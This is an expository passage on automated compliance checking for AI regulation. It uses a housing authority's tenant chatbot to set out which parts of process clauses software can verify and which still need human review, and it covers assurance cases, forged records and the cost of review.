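Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, think automated compliance is inevitable because AI systems change faster than people can assess them. They want compliance software to receive every relevant fact, kept up to date, with proof of any fact from an untrusted source. If a fact is missing, the software may wrongly report compliance. They acknowledge that proving facts remotely is still an open problem.

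### The three clauses, claim by claim

A process clause contains several claims, and software can check some of them much better than others. For MEASURE 1.3, on independent assessors:

| Claim | Evidence | Automatic check | Human judgment | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer didn't build the chatbot | Sign-off; code history | At least one reviewer is not among the code's authors | Did the reviewer help in ways that left no trace in the code? | That the reviewer is free of pressure from the developers |
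| The reviewer can delay a release | Release settings; past releases | The software blocks a release without the reviewer's approval | Who can override the block, and have they done so? | That the reviewer would dare to use this power |
| The reviewer challenged the developers well | Review report; developers' answers | The report predates the release, and every finding has an answer | Are the findings important and the answers adequate? | That the reviewer looked in the right places |

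A machine can only partly check the claim about delay, because a manager may be able to change the release settings. A capable language model might help check the quality of the challenge by comparing the chatbot's raw replies with the review report and listing disclosures that the reviewer missed. Someone with authority would still have to decide whether those omissions should stop the release.

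For MEASURE 1.2, on reassessing metrics and safeguards:

| Claim | Evidence | Automatic check | Human judgment | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reassess the metrics regularly and after changes | Review tickets; release notes | A completed review follows each new tool within 30 days | Is 30 days soon enough for this tool? | That anyone questioned the metrics |
| The safeguards still work | Results from deliberately planted faults | The safeguards catch every planted fault | Do the planted faults resemble real ones? | Protection against faults nobody planted |
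| The metrics suit the present use | Reasons for each metric; error reports | Each metric has a reason dated within the past year | Is the reason good, and what is missing? | That the metrics cover what matters to tenants |

If the authority had used the 30-day rule when its chatbot became able to change email addresses, the missing review would have triggered an alert a month later. A careless employee could also have closed the ticket with the word "reviewed", and the check would have passed.

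For MEASURE 3.3, on complaints and appeals:

| Claim | Evidence | Automatic check | Human judgment | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people can report problems and appeal | Complaint log; test appeals | Test appeals by email, web form and letter get a decision within 14 days | Can tenants with little English or no internet access appeal? | That tenants know about the process |
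| An officer considers each appeal and can reverse a decision | Case files; billing records | Someone opened each file before deciding, and successful appeals led to corrected bills | Are the decisions fair? | That the officer read the file carefully |
| Feedback changes the metrics | Complaint numbers; history of the test suite | Changes to the tests link to complaint numbers | Do the changes address the complaints? | That the most serious complaints had any effect |

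Access records are especially useful because the case system creates them while people work. If the log contains 40 signed decisions but nobody opened 31 of the files, the signatures are very little evidence of review. An officer could start opening every file for two seconds, but a reviewer could see this in the same records.

### Holding the evidence together

An assurance case, such as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, cites AMLAS, a method for building such arguments about machine-learning components from hazard analysis, data management plans and evidence of robustness. Zhou notes that earlier assurance work mostly concerned classifiers and perception systems and gave little guidance on generative systems.

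At the housing authority, the main claim might be that tenants have adequate protection against the chatbot's mistakes. It would depend on three smaller claims:

- The chatbot rarely discloses tenants' debts. The evidence is the privacy test.
- Someone independent has challenged the privacy test. The evidence is the code history, the review report and an interview with the reviewer.
- Tenants can get mistakes corrected. The evidence is the appeals log, the test appeals and calls to tenants.

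The authority can accept the main claim only if all three smaller claims hold. If the privacy test and the review are excellent but the appeals office is closed, the main claim fails.

An output test can support part of a process claim. If the chatbot reliably gives the correct appeals address, the assurance case would use that result to support the claim that tenants who ask can find the office. It would also show that evidence that the office responds to appeals is still missing.

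Software could enforce this separation. An OSCAL results file already has a field for what the assessors examined. The authority could set a rule that MEASURE 3.3 stays open unless at least one current piece of evidence lists the appeals process as its subject. A high score on a scan of the chatbot would then not affect the clause's status. The rule would work only if people filled in the field honestly, and someone would still have to read the argument, the step at which the Nimrod's safety case failed.

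With this evidence, the authority could also replace a misleading line in its compliance report:

| Version | Report line |
|---|---|
| Misleading | MEASURE 3.3: PASS, 100% |
| Accurate | MEASURE 3.3, complaints and appeals: open. Tenants made 40 appeals from July to September, and the office decided 34 of them within 14 days. An outside reviewer read 11 decisions and questioned two. Nobody has yet checked whether tenants know how to appeal. |

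The chatbot's results on false promises and misinformation belong elsewhere in the report, under the names of those tests.

### Forged records, small firms and the cost of review

People can forge records. An employee can backdate a review, and in Git, which tracks code history, anyone can enter another person's name as the author of a change. Storing copies with an outside party makes later changes easier to detect but doesn't prevent a false entry at the start. Comparing records with people's experience is a stronger safeguard. If the office invented 10 of its 40 decisions, a reviewer who called 10 of the 40 tenants at random would have a 96 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 10, assuming everyone answered.

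Staff may also create genuine records mainly for the checker. Sociologists have found this decoupling between formal procedures and daily work, and an automatic check that rewards closed tickets can encourage it. Records that arise from the work itself, such as a corrected bill, are harder to produce just to pass a check. Some can also be made public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that the new rules require cloud providers to show their federal customers at least 30 days of history on the availability of core services. A housing authority could similarly publish the age of its oldest open appeal.

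Small firms may have few records to check. In a company of three people who all write code, nobody would pass the test for an independent reviewer. That result would be accurate, and the company could ask someone at another firm to do the review. If it gets 12 complaints a year, it needs only a spreadsheet to record them, and a person can read that spreadsheet in less time than it takes to automate the check.

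Even established companies find machine-readable records burdensome. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) describes the response to a proposal that cloud providers supply security evidence in this form. Most comments expressed deep concern about the complexity. FedRAMP decided to require complete machine-readable evidence only for its highest certification level and planned to give existing providers until November 2027. It also kept requiring human-readable versions.

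Human review is also expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 to assess one AI system under the EU AI Act. Record checks can reduce both by showing reviewers where to look. The software would flag the six late appeals among the authority's 40. The reviewer could read those six and, because a prompt decision can still be bad, five of the others chosen at random. At 20 minutes each, the 11 files would take 3 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for all 40.
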